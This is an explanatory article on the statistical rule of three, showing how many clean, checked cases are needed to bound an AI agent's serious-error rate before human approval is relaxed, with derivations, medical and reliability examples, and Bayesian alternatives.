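# The rule of three: how many clean cases it takes to bound an AI system's rate of serious errors

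## What a clean record can and cannot say

The rule of three is a statistical formula that converts the length of a record with no failures into an upper limit on how often failures might still be happening. Medical researchers have long used it for side effects that no patient in a trial has yet suffered. It now bears on when a person may stop checking the work of an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by running commands, sending messages or changing files.

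Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to propose refunds, and an employee approves or rejects each one. The employee has approved ten in a row, and the shop's manager suggests letting the agent issue refunds by itself. That would be a promotion, which means allowing the agent to take a class of actions without a person approving each one.

Many people make the manager's suggestion. The software vendor Viktor advises on its blog that ten consecutive clean runs are a sensible default before people relax their review of an internal task, and twenty for anything that reaches outsiders. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, describes a more elaborate scheme with four tiers. An agent moves up by keeping its score up across a window of 50 actions, and in the top tier it has full access and people audit its work only afterwards. Many users give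 agents more autonomy without any scheme. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, The Decoder's account of a study by the AI company Anthropic, reports that new users of the coding agent Claude Code let every action through automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 percent.

Suppose that the refund agent in truth gets one refund in ten badly wrong. The chance that any single refund is fine is then 0.9, and the chance that ten in a row are fine is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, which comes to 0.35. So an agent that nobody would knowingly leave alone with the shop's money has a better than one-in-three chance of producing exactly the record that the manager finds reassuring. If twenty shops each ran such an agent, about seven of them would see ten clean refunds. The same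 multiplication gives the chance of a clean record for other error rates and longer tests:

| True error rate | 10 trials | 50 trials | 300 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 34.9% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 59.9% | 7.7% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 74.1% |

Ten clean refunds are some evidence about an agent's error rate. An agent that erred half the time would complete ten without an error only about once in a thousand attempts, so the manager can set that possibility aside. Longer clean records exclude smaller error rates, but even a long test can miss rare errors. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the chance of a clean result on public sets of prompts that developers use to test whether a model gives harmful answers. One widely used set, AdvBench, has 520 prompts.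 A model that answers harmfully once in a thousand times would still have a 59.4 percent chance of giving no harmful answers on the whole set.

### Trials and serious errors

A trial, or case, is an occasion when the system could have made the error in question and a person or program checked the result. If the error is a refund paid to the wrong account, an action that only looks up an order is not a trial, so a log of ten approved actions may contain only two or three trials.

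An approval doesn't amount to a check either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic published these numbers to argue for replacing the human checker with an automatic one, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so the exact percentage may not carry over to other settings. Even so, the refusal rate is far lower than the word "approved" suggests. In the refund case, the employee's click shows only that the employee let the refund through. The refund counts as a trial only after someone looks up whether the right customer got the right amount.

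In medicine, too, a study that mentions no side effects should not be counted as having found none. In *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007) advise reviewers that it is usually safest to assume the investigators did not look for such effects or did not record them.

The count of errors and the count of trials also have to use the same unit. Kaur takes an example from the published test results for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The testers gave the model 328 prompts and scored five responses to each, for a total of 1,640. They reported that four of the prompts had led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a rate per prompt of four in 328. Users would face a rate per response, which nobody can work out because the results do not include the number of harmful responses.

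A serious error is an outcome that the testers define, before the test starts, as bad enough to count against the system. Under Viktor's advice, for example, a correction to the facts or to the target of a task ends the agent's streak, but a correction to the formatting does not.

The definition of a serious error has to come first because it is easy to adjust later. Suppose the agent sends its seventh refund to the right customer twice. If nobody has decided in advance whether a double payment counts, a manager who wants the promotion can call it a glitch, and the record stays clean. For this reason, Kaur recommends that laboratories register their harm categories and decision criteria before they decide on deployment. Loke and colleagues also want reviewers of medical studies to classify adverse effects in advance, so that they do not pick out a few ad hoc after seeing the data.

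The error rate also depends on how an error is defined. Kaur points out that a stricter judge, who flags borderline answers, will find more harm in the same model. An agent therefore has a separate rate for each kind of error that someone has defined, and a clean record on payments to the wrong account doesn't show that the agent pays the right amount.

### Observed rate, true rate and upper bound

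The observed error rate is the number of serious errors divided by the number of trials. It is zero for any clean record, whether the record has ten trials or ten thousand. Testing can only estimate the true error rate, written *p*, which is the long-run share of trials that end in a serious error. This is roughly the rate the shop would find if the agent went on issuing refunds under the same conditions for years and somebody checked them all.

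In AI 800-3, its 2026 statistical model for AI evaluations, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly distinguishes between an AI model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of test questions and its accuracy across the wider universe of questions like them. The two can differ considerably. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, told fellow surgeons that a complication absent from a series of operations can still happen. Some surgeons at the time were claiming keyhole operations with no deaths and even no complications.

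Every clean record has an observed error rate of zero, so that rate cannot help the manager tell a short record from a long one. The manager can instead use the upper bound, which is the highest error rate that the record does not rule out. Taneja and Weber (2026), whose company sells software for controlling agents, calculated this bound in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* for the common practice of promoting an agent after ten clean approvals, and got 25.9 percent. An agent with that true error rate would get through ten trials clean one time in twenty, and a worse agent would do so less often. Ten trials are therefore too few to tell an agent that fails a quarter of the time from one that never fails.

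Eypasch describes the bound as a good estimate of the worst case compatible with the data. It does not predict the actual error rate, which for the refund agent may be far below 26 percent. A second agent with 300 clean refunds would have a much lower bound because it had been tested more, but it would not necessarily be more reliable.

We choose a confidence level to set how unlikely a clean record must be under a given error rate before we rule that rate out. At the usual level of 95 percent, we rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty. Ten clean refunds rule out error rates above 37 percent at the 99 percent level, and above 15 percent at the 80 percent level.

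The confidence level describes how often the method gives a correct result over many uses. *What are confidence intervals?*, a page of NIST's statistics handbook, explains that if people drew samples repeatedly and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value. For an upper bound, this means that the bound is at or above the true error rate in at least 95 percent of the repetitions. An agent with a true error rate of 30 percent, for example, makes no errors in about 3 of every 100 ten-trial tests. The method then gives a bound of 25.9 percent, which is too low. In the other 97 tests, the agent makes at least one error and the bound is 39 percent or more, which is high enough.

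The shop has to decide whether a bound of 26 percent is acceptable. The tolerated rate is the highest error rate that the person responsible will accept. That person has to set it before the test, because a manager who sees the bound first can always decide that it is tolerable. The choice depends on how much harm an error does and on the volume of work. At an error rate of 1 percent, an agent that issues 200 refunds a day makes two serious errors a day on average. For coding agents, Taneja and Weber suggest tolerating 10 percent in low-stakes work such as reading files and editing documentation, and 2 percent in changes to business logic, the code that carries out a company's own rules. Ten clean approvals are too few to show that an agent meets either figure.

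### The rule and its assumptions

If *n* trials have produced no serious error, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the true error rate at about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. After 300 clean trials the bound is 3/300, or 1 percent. Loke and colleagues use the same number for a medical treatment. If none of 300 participants suffers an adverse effect, the effect might still be as frequent as 1 in 100, but it is unlikely to be more frequent. The approximation works well for more than about 30 trials. For shorter records, such as the ten refunds, the exact calculation is better. A shop that tolerates a 1 percent error rate would want about 300 checked refunds before it promoted the agent.

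The rule depends on three assumptions. The first is that the trials are independent, so an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another. The second is that the trials resemble the conditions of use, so the refunds in the test are as varied and difficult as the ones the agent will handle without human approval. The third is that whoever checked the results would have noticed any error, such as a payment to the wrong customer.

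## The rule of three, its origin and its derivation

C. L. Rümke stated the rule of three in 1975, in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. If none of *n* patients has had a side effect, Rümke gave three in *n* as the upper limit on its rate, and added that the rate is almost surely not above five in *n*. Many writers instead credit the rule to J. A. Hanley and A. Lippman-Hand, who published *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1983. Eypasch calls it Hanley's formula, and Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, write that the 1983 paper proposed it first.

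Hanley and Lippman-Hand cite that letter. Between the two publications, T. A. Louis treated the case of zero events in a one-page note for statisticians, *Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Parameter After Observing No Successes* (1981). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) cites Louis and the 1983 paper for the rule, but not Rümke. The rule approximates the result that an older general method, published by C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson in 1934, gives for zero events.

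The 1983 paper made the rule widely known among doctors. It also discussed how people interpret a count of zero bad events, with examples including a surgeon with a perfect record, a vaccine trial without major side effects and an airline that had never had a fatal accident.

Eypasch then brought the rule to surgeons in 1995, in the *British Medical Journal*, by applying it to published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations. None of the series included a major blood vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or to death, but the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ran from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series. One report called keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix. Eypasch thought such a statement premature or even irresponsible if it rested on a single study.

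### From a clean record to 3/n

Suppose every trial has the same chance *p* of ending in a serious error, and the trials are independent. One trial is then clean with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* trials are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For the refund agent with a 10 percent error rate, this formula gives the 35 percent chance of ten clean refunds.

The manager has the opposite problem, because the record is known and the error rate is not. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean record becomes, so there is exactly one error rate at which its probability is 5 percent. That rate is the upper bound at 95 percent confidence. To find it, we solve

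(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking the *n*th root of both sides and rearranging gives the exact bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten refunds, the tenth root of 0.05 is 0.741, so the bound is 0.259, the 25.9 percent that Taneja and Weber calculated.

Few people can take a tenth root in their heads, let alone a 300th, and the rule of three avoids the need. We go back to the equation and take the natural logarithm of both sides:

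*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. At an error rate of 1 percent, for example, it is −0.01005. Replacing the logarithm with −*p* gives *np* ≈ 2.996, and so

*p* ≈ 2.996/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

The number three therefore comes from the choice of 95 percent confidence and has nothing to do with medicine or the kind of error.

Both approximations raise the bound, so the rule always gives a value slightly above the exact one, which errs on the side of caution. Rounding 2.996 to 3 adds about 0.14 percent, however long the record is. Replacing −ln(1 − *p*) with *p* also raises the bound, because −ln(1 − *p*) is always larger than *p*, but this effect shrinks as the record grows. It is the larger of the two effects up to about 1,000 trials, and beyond that the rounding matters more.

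| Clean trials | Exact bound | Rule of three | Excess over the exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 16% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 5% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 1.6% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The usual advice to use the rule only for more than 30 trials is a judgment call. Eypasch did not consider the gap between the rule and the exact formula substantial even at 20 trials, where the rule gives a bound of 15 percent and the exact formula gives 14 percent. The rule doesn't work for very short records. After two clean trials, it gives a bound of 150 percent, while the exact formula gives 78 percent.

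To close the gap, R. H. Browne proposed 3/(*n* + 1.7) instead, in one of the letters that make up Browne and Eddings (2002), *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*. This gives 25.6 percent for ten trials, and for more than three trials it stays within 1 percent of the exact bound. However, it falls slightly below that bound, so it lacks the small margin of caution in Rümke's version.

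Browne also remarked that few people outside statistics know the exact formula, but printed it with 0.95 where 0.05 belongs, as Winkler pointed out in a reply. For ten clean refunds, the misprinted formula gives a bound of 0.5 percent, about fifty times too low. Comparing the result with 3/*n* would catch the mistake at once, which is a good reason to remember the rule even when a computer does the calculation.

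W. D. Eddings, the other correspondent, interpreted the bound without relying on the idea of repeated tests. A system that never errs is certain to produce a clean record. The exact 95 percent bound is the error rate at which a clean record is one twentieth as probable as that. Eddings recommended showing readers the whole curve (1 − *p*)^*n* so that they could choose their own cut-off.

### The exact bound and the Clopper-Pearson interval

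The exact formula is the zero-error case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, which puts limits on an error rate after any number of errors. The interval's upper limit is the error rate at which there would be only a small chance of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) gives that chance as a sum, with one term for each count from zero to the observed number. With no errors, the only term is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so a pocket calculator is enough to find the upper limit. With one or more errors, finding it usually requires software.

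Statisticians call this interval exact because it uses the actual probabilities of zero, one, two or more errors in *n* trials, while many other methods approximate them with a bell curve. This explanation comes from *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), which compares ways of calculating confidence intervals for image-analysis systems. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) uses the word for an interval that reaches its stated confidence level at every sample size. Methods based on a bell curve may reach it only as the sample grows.

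The actual confidence is often higher than the guaranteed minimum. A test of ten refunds can never give a bound below 25.9 percent, so the bound is always high enough for an agent with a true error rate of 1 percent. For agents whose true error rate is just above 25.9 percent, the bound is high enough about 95 percent of the time.

The confidence interval formula that most students learn first gives nonsense when a sample contains no errors. The interval is the observed error rate plus or minus a multiple of the standard error, which estimates how much the observed rate would vary between samples. With no errors, the observed rate and the estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval runs from zero to zero.

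Looney and McCracken (2012), in *Much Ado About Almost Nothing*, met this problem in a study of dental equipment. A dentist wanted to know whether three electrical devices would interfere with a neurostimulator, an implant that sends electrical pulses to nerves. The implant worked properly in all 70 trials, and the dentist asked for a reasonable upper bound on its failure rate. Looney and McCracken used eight methods and got bounds between 3.2 and 5.8 percent. The Clopper-Pearson bound was 4.2 percent, and the rule of three gives 4.3 percent.

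The lowest of the eight figures came from the mid-P method, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For a clean record this means solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.10, so the method labels the ordinary 90 percent bound as a 95 percent bound. An implant with a failure rate just above 3.2 percent would have no failures in 70 trials one time in ten, and the mid-P bound would then be too low. Looney and McCracken preferred the Clopper-Pearson bound for clean records, partly for its simple formula and partly because its length was moderate compared with the others. If a "95 percent" bound in a methods section is clearly below 3/*n*, the choice of method is a likely reason.

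### Other confidence levels

The 0.05 in the derivation is the chance of a clean record when the true error rate equals the bound. Replacing it with another probability gives a rule for another confidence level, and the multiplier is minus the natural logarithm of that probability.

| Confidence level | Chance of a clean record at the bound | Multiplier of 1/*n* | Bound after 300 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
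| 50% | 50% | 0.7 | 0.2% |
| 80% | 20% | 1.6 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.3 | 0.8% |
| 95% | 5% | 3.0 | 1.0% |
| 99% | 1% | 4.6 | 1.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 6.9 | 2.3% |

Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 percent cuts the risk of a misleading clean record to a fifth, and keeping the same bound takes only about 50 percent more trials.

Rümke's "five in *n*" belongs in the same table. Since *e*⁻⁵ is 0.0067, a side effect with a rate of five in *n* would go unobserved in only about 0.7 percent of studies. That corresponds to 99.3 percent confidence, which fits the words "almost surely". Medical Algorithms' *Rule of thumb by Rumke for the upper confidence limits* credits Rümke with the multipliers 3, 4.61 and 5.30. The larger two correspond to 99 and 99.5 percent confidence, and five lies between them.

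Some engineers use the 50 percent row as a single estimate of the failure rate. Razzaghi (2002), in *On the Estimation of Binomial Success Probability With Zero Occurrence in Sample*, traces the formula 1 − 0.5^(1/*n*) to R. T. Bailey, whose method is used to analyse the risk of setting off explosives. For ten clean trials, the formula gives 6.7 percent. *Zero Failure Calculations*, documentation from the engineering software company PTC, advises readers to interpret such a figure very carefully. A system with that failure rate would produce a clean record half the time, so a worse system could easily produce one too.

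Quigley and colleagues warn that pessimism compounds when people combine bounds that have the same confidence level. Suppose one AI agent identifies the customer for each refund and another sets the amount, and each has passed its own test of 300 independent cases without an error. Each agent's error rate has an upper bound of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, and a manager might add these bounds to get 2 percent for the pair. But if both error rates were 1 percent, the chance of two clean tests would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, so the 2 percent bound has a confidence level of 99.75 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the bound on the sum of the two rates is still about 1 percent, because the chance that both tests come out clean depends almost entirely on that sum.

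### Why some programs give 3.7 instead of 3

Statistical software may give a larger bound than the rule does. For 100 clean trials, the rule gives 3 percent, while Bland's *Detecting a single event* gives 3.6 percent. Bland's table gives 31 percent for ten clean trials and 0.37 percent for 1,000. R-bloggers' *Example 10.8* gives the multiplier as 3.69 rather than 3.

These larger figures come from two-sided intervals, which have a lower limit as well as an upper one. A two-sided 95 percent interval splits the 5 percent risk of error equally between its two ends, so the upper limit is the error rate at which a clean record has a 2.5 percent chance, and minus the logarithm of 0.025 is 3.69. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes how to get a one-sided bound by putting the full 5 percent at the upper end.

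After a clean record, the lower limit of the two-sided 95 percent interval is zero. The 2.5 percent set aside for error rates below that limit goes unused, because no rate can be negative. According to GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a guide to the company's statistics program, the reported "95 percent" interval therefore has 97.5 percent confidence. Users who want 95 percent confidence can request a 90 percent interval. GraphPad keeps the two-sided calculation so that results with and without events are comparable.

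Eypasch calls 3/*n* the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval, and R-bloggers uses almost the same words for 3.69/*n*. Eypasch's derivation leaves 5 percent at the upper end, so 3/*n* is a one-sided bound, while 3.69/*n* is two-sided. Bringing the exact bound down to 1 percent takes 299 clean trials if it is one-sided and 368 if it is two-sided. Bland suggests 350, which leaves the two-sided bound at 1.05 percent. The manager of the online shop wants to know only whether the error rate might be too high, so the one-sided bound fits the decision.

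With ten trials, the rule of three gives 30 percent and the two-sided exact bound is 31 percent. This closeness can mislead anyone trying to tell the one-sided and two-sided versions apart. It is a coincidence, because the rule approximates the one-sided bound and happens to overshoot it by nearly as much as the two-sided bound does.

### Hours and miles

Some failures don't occur in separate trials. A fan can fail at any moment while it runs, and a car can crash at any point on a road. In such cases we measure exposure, written *T*, in hours or miles, and bound the number of failures per hour or mile.

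The derivation is almost the same, except that we divide the exposure *T* into tiny slices and treat each one as a trial. If failures occur at a constant rate *r*, the chance of seeing none over the whole exposure is *e*^(−*rT*). Setting this to 0.05 gives *r* = 2.996/*T*, or about 3/*T*. Because the slices are so small, the logarithm needs no approximation, and the only inaccuracy comes from rounding 2.996 to 3. If a fleet of cars covers a million miles without a crash of some defined kind, the 95 percent upper bound is about three such crashes per million miles.

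ReliaWiki's *1P-Exponential Data Analysis with No Failures* takes an example from a textbook by Meeker and Escobar in which 70 fans ran for 200 hours each without a failure. The total exposure is 14,000 hours, so the upper bound at 95 percent confidence is 2.1 failures per 10,000 hours. This is equivalent to a lower bound of about 4,670 hours on the average time to failure. Reliability engineers usually write the formula with a percentile of the chi-squared distribution. PTC explains that with zero failures this distribution reduces to a simple exponential, so the percentile can be calculated without a table. The relevant percentile is 5.99, half of which is again 2.996.

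Adding up the hours of 70 fans is valid only if the failure rate is constant over time. No fan ran for more than 200 hours, so the test could not have shown whether the bearings begin to wear out after, say, 1,000 hours. If they do, the figure of 4,670 hours is far too high.

People testing AI agents also need to choose the unit of exposure carefully. Suppose an agent runs for 600 hours without deleting a file it should have kept. The formula gives an upper bound of one wrong deletion per 200 hours. But if the agent deleted only 12 files in that time, there were only 12 trials, and the exact upper bound on the share of deletions that go wrong is 22 percent. The hourly bound holds only while the agent deletes files as rarely as it did in the test, so it would not apply to a new job that involved clearing out old folders.

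### A new contrast agent with no reactions

Hanley and Lippman-Hand's best-known example, retold by Winkler and colleagues, concerns a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make parts of the body easier to see on a scan. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, or 0.15 percent. A new agent comes onto the market, and a report soon describes 167 patients who received it, none of whom had a serious reaction.

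The rule of three gives 3/167, or 1.8 percent, as the upper bound on the new contrast agent's risk. That is twelve times the old agent's known risk of 0.15 percent. The report therefore doesn't show that the new agent is safer, even though its observed rate is zero, because the data don't exclude a risk ten times as high as the old agent's.

We can also ask how often a contrast agent no better than the old one would produce the same report. Each patient would have a 99.85 percent chance of avoiding a reaction, and 0.9985 multiplied by itself 167 times is 0.78. So 78 percent of such reports would show no reactions at all. The same calculation works for other levels of risk:

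| True risk of the new contrast agent | Reactions expected in 167 patients | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015% (a tenth of the old risk) | 0.03 | 98% |
| 0.15% (the same) | 0.25 | 78% |
| 0.30% (double) | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.75% (five times) | 1.25 | 28% |
| 1.5% (ten times) | 2.5 | 8% |

A product with a tenth of the old risk would cause no reactions in 167 patients 98 percent of the time, and a product with double the old risk would cause none 61 percent of the time. These chances are too close for us to learn much from the report about which product we have. The sample is too small, because even the old contrast agent would cause only a quarter of a reaction on average among 167 patients. Bringing the bound down to the old risk would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction, and showing an improvement would take more.

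Quigley and colleagues object that a worst case is of limited use to a hospital choosing between two procedures. They suggest estimating the risk after a clean record as 0.4/*n*, which approximates the estimate with the smallest worst-case expected error. In one of their examples, a national audit had found that 1 percent of deaths from sepsis were avoidable. A hospital changed its treatment and then saw no avoidable deaths among 50 patients. The rule of three gives a bound of 6 percent, while their formula gives an estimate of 0.8 percent, which they take to suggest that the change reduced the risk.

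The evidence for that reduction is weak. If the change had done nothing and the risk had stayed at 1 percent, the hospital would still have had a 61 percent chance of no avoidable deaths among 50 patients. In the other example, a hospital introduced a new check on feeding tubes, where the old risk was 0.4 percent, and then inserted 125 tubes without a known complication. The chance of that record with no improvement is also 61 percent. An estimate of 0.4/*n* may be a sensible number for a budget, but with enough clean cases it falls below the old risk, whatever that risk was, and it does so well before the clean record would be unlikely without an improvement.

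A radiologist may have other reasons to think that the new contrast agent is about as safe as the old one, such as a similar chemical structure. The rule of three doesn't take that knowledge into account, so Winkler and colleagues use a Bayesian calculation that does.

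## How a clean record should change belief

The manager of the online shop wants to know how probable it is that the refund agent can safely work alone. Ten clean refunds give an upper bound of 25.9 percent on the agent's error rate, at a confidence level of 95 percent. The 95 percent describes how the method performs over many tests. It isn't the probability that this agent's error rate is below 25.9 percent, so it doesn't answer the manager's question.

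A hypothetical marketplace has 1,000 refund agents, 950 with a true error rate of 30 percent and 50 with a rate of 1 percent. Each agent handles ten checked refunds. About 27 of the bad agents and 45 of the good ones finish without an error, so 37 percent of the agents with clean records have an error rate above the bound. The method still works as described, because it gives a high enough bound in 97 percent of the bad agents' tests. But every bound that is too low comes from a clean record, and the agents with clean records are the ones that get promoted. If the marketplace had 950 good agents and 50 bad ones, only about 0.2 percent of the clean records would belong to bad agents. The probability the manager wants therefore depends on the mix of agents before the test, which the manager can't learn from the ten refunds alone.

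The manager may also ask how likely the next refund is to go wrong. Laplace's rule of succession gives an answer between the observed rate of zero, which is too low, and the bound, which is too high. After *y* errors in *n* trials, the rule estimates the chance of an error on the next trial as (*y* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For ten clean refunds, that is 1/12, or 8.3 percent.

The rule assumes that every error rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally plausible before the test. Agresti, in lecture slides on the history of the subject, traces this assumption to Thomas Bayes in 1763 and Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1774. Laplace applied the rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds should be far higher for anyone who understands what makes it rise.

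### From prior to posterior

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a distribution describing what someone believes about the error rate before the test. We multiply the prior at each error rate *p* by the probability of the test result at that rate, which for a clean record of *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. We then rescale the result so that it totals 1, which gives the posterior, the distribution describing belief after the test.

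The arithmetic is easiest with a family of curves called beta distributions. The height of a Beta(*a*, *b*) curve is proportional to

*p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1)

Multiplying this by (1 − *p*)^*n* only adds *n* to the second exponent, so a clean record turns a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior into a Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*) posterior. If the test includes *r* errors, the posterior is Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*). Winkler and colleagues interpret the prior as equivalent to having already seen *a* errors in *a* + *b* trials.

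The mean of a beta distribution, *a*/(*a* + *b*), is also the chance of an error on the next trial, because it averages the error rate over all the values the manager still considers possible. The uniform prior, which treats all rates alike, is Beta(1, 1). Ten clean refunds turn it into Beta(1, 11), with a mean of 1/12, which is Laplace's answer.

The error rate has a 95 percent probability of being below the posterior's 95th percentile. B. D. Jovanovic and P. S. Levy showed in 1997 that with a uniform prior this percentile is approximately 3/(*n* + 1). The exact value is 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n*+1)), the same as the ordinary exact bound for a record one trial longer. For ten clean refunds, the percentile is 23.8 percent and the ordinary exact bound is 25.9 percent. John D. Cook derives the rule both ways in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (2010) and remarks that the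 Bayesian derivation allows people to say that *p* is probably less than 3/*n*. They can say so only if they accept the uniform prior.

The rule limits the average number of errors, and the actual count in a batch varies around that average. After 300 clean refunds, the bound is 1 percent, or an average of three errors per 300 refunds. Some people also read this as a forecast that the next 300 refunds will contain at most three errors, which Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) call incorrect in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1 percent would make more than three errors in about 35 percent of batches of 300.

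With a uniform prior and a long clean record, the next batch of the same size has about a one-half chance of no errors, a one-quarter chance of one error, a one-eighth chance of two, and so on. The chance of three or fewer is then 93.75 percent, just short of 95 percent, and the chance of four or fewer is 96.9 percent. Tuyl and colleagues therefore suggest a "Rule of Four" for the number of future errors. Under the same prior, a shop with 300 clean refunds still has about an even chance of at least one serious error in the next 300.

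### Priors that are supposed to be neutral

A uniform prior is less neutral than it may seem. R. A. Fisher objected in 1956, as Agresti notes, that uniform priors on other scales lead to different results. A manager who has no idea how often a refund goes wrong presumably also has no idea how often two refunds in a row would both go wrong. But a uniform prior for the chance that both go wrong, *p*², amounts to a Beta(2, 1) prior for *p*. After ten clean refunds, that prior gives a 2/13, or 15 percent, chance of an error on the next one, compared with 8.3 percent under a uniform prior for *p*.

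Statisticians have proposed several other "noninformative" priors, which are intended to influence the result as little as possible. Most have the form Beta(*a*, *a*). Harold Jeffreys's version sets *a* to one half, which makes the result independent of the scale. Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, recommends one third, because the posterior is then about equally likely to lie above or below the observed rate. That property holds only if the record contains at least one error and at least one clean trial. For ten clean refunds, the priors give these results:

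| Prior | Chance that the next refund goes wrong | 95th percentile of the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 8.3% | 23.8% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 4.5% | 17.1% |
| Kerman, Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 3.1% | 13.7% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 1.0% | 5.8% |

We can bring both columns as close to zero as we like by making *a* smaller still. When *a* is below 1, the prior is U-shaped, with much of the belief near 0 and near 100 percent. A clean record eliminates the upper end and leaves the belief concentrated near 0. Winkler and colleagues conclude that nobody can call the analysis objective when schools of thought about neutrality give such different answers.

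More trials make all of these percentiles smaller, but the ratios between them stay roughly the same. Kerman points out that when a record has no events, the percentiles relative to 1/*n* depend only on the prior. For long clean records, the 95th percentile is about 3/*n* with the uniform prior, 1.9/*n* with Jeffreys's and 1.5/*n* with Kerman's. So two people with supposedly neutral priors could still disagree about the 95th percentile by a factor of two after 10,000 clean trials.

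The prior is harder to choose when a test finds no errors. *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* (Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt, 2017) compares two possible results of a test with 75 trials. Almost any ordinary prior will do if 40 trials succeed, but the analyst has to choose the prior with great care if all 75 do.

Tuyl and colleagues found that among the common noninformative priors, only the uniform prior and one proposed by Arnold Zellner agree with the rule of three. They prefer the uniform prior, but Winkler and colleagues would reject it for most practical problems. Like every symmetric prior, it gives a 50 percent chance that the error rate is above one half, and no radiologist believes there is a 50 percent chance that a new contrast agent will harm most patients.

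Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, derive the estimate of 0.4/*n* without stating a prior. They minimise the worst-case error in the probability that a future sample of the same size contains no more events than the first, rather than the error in the rate itself. They argue that the standard methods are too pessimistic. Once a record contains an event, their estimate is essentially the observed rate.

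For ten clean refunds the formula gives 4 percent, which is between the figures for the Jeffreys and Kerman priors. A manager who uses the formula therefore gets much the same answer as someone with one of those priors. The 4 percent is a single best guess, so it should be compared with Laplace's 8.3 percent, which is also a single estimate, and not with the upper bound of 25.9 percent.

### A prior from the old contrast agent

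Winkler and colleagues recommend a prior that uses existing knowledge. For the new contrast agent, with no serious reactions in 167 patients, they set the prior mean at 0.15 percent, the known risk of the old one. They also assumed a 95 percent chance that the new risk was below 0.75 percent, five times the old risk. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution fits both judgments. It is equivalent to 0.042 reactions among 28 imaginary patients.

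After the 167 patients, the posterior is Beta(0.042, 194.96), and the chance that the next patient has a serious reaction is 0.022 percent. The 95th percentile of the risk is 0.11 percent, while the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent. The two methods give opposite impressions of the same report, since the Bayesian calculation puts the probability that the new contrast agent is safer above 95 percent. Winkler and colleagues also varied the strength of the prior from 1 to 5,000 imaginary patients while keeping its mean at 0.15 percent. The 95th percentile changed substantially but never rose above 0.4 percent.

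The prior carries only as much weight as 28 patients, compared with 167 real ones, but it accounts for most of the confidence that the new contrast agent is no riskier than the old one. Under this prior, the probability that the new agent is no riskier is 89 percent before anybody has received it. The clean record raises that figure to 96 percent.

Akande, in *Operationalizing Data Analysis; Selecting Priors*, uses the same medical example as a warning to statistics students, drawing on Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008), in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*. The slides compare four priors that all have 0.15 percent as their centre, whether as the mean, the median or the most likely value. A hundred patients then receive the new contrast agent. The table gives the probability that it is no riskier than the old one:

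| Prior | Before the test | After no reactions in 100 | After one reaction in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 666), mean 0.15% | 63% | 68% | 32% |
| Beta(0.05, 33.33), mean 0.15% | 88% | 94% | 16% |
| Beta(1.6, 407.4), most likely value 0.15% | 22% | 29% | 7% |
| Beta(1.05, 497), median 0.15% | 50% | 57% | 21% |

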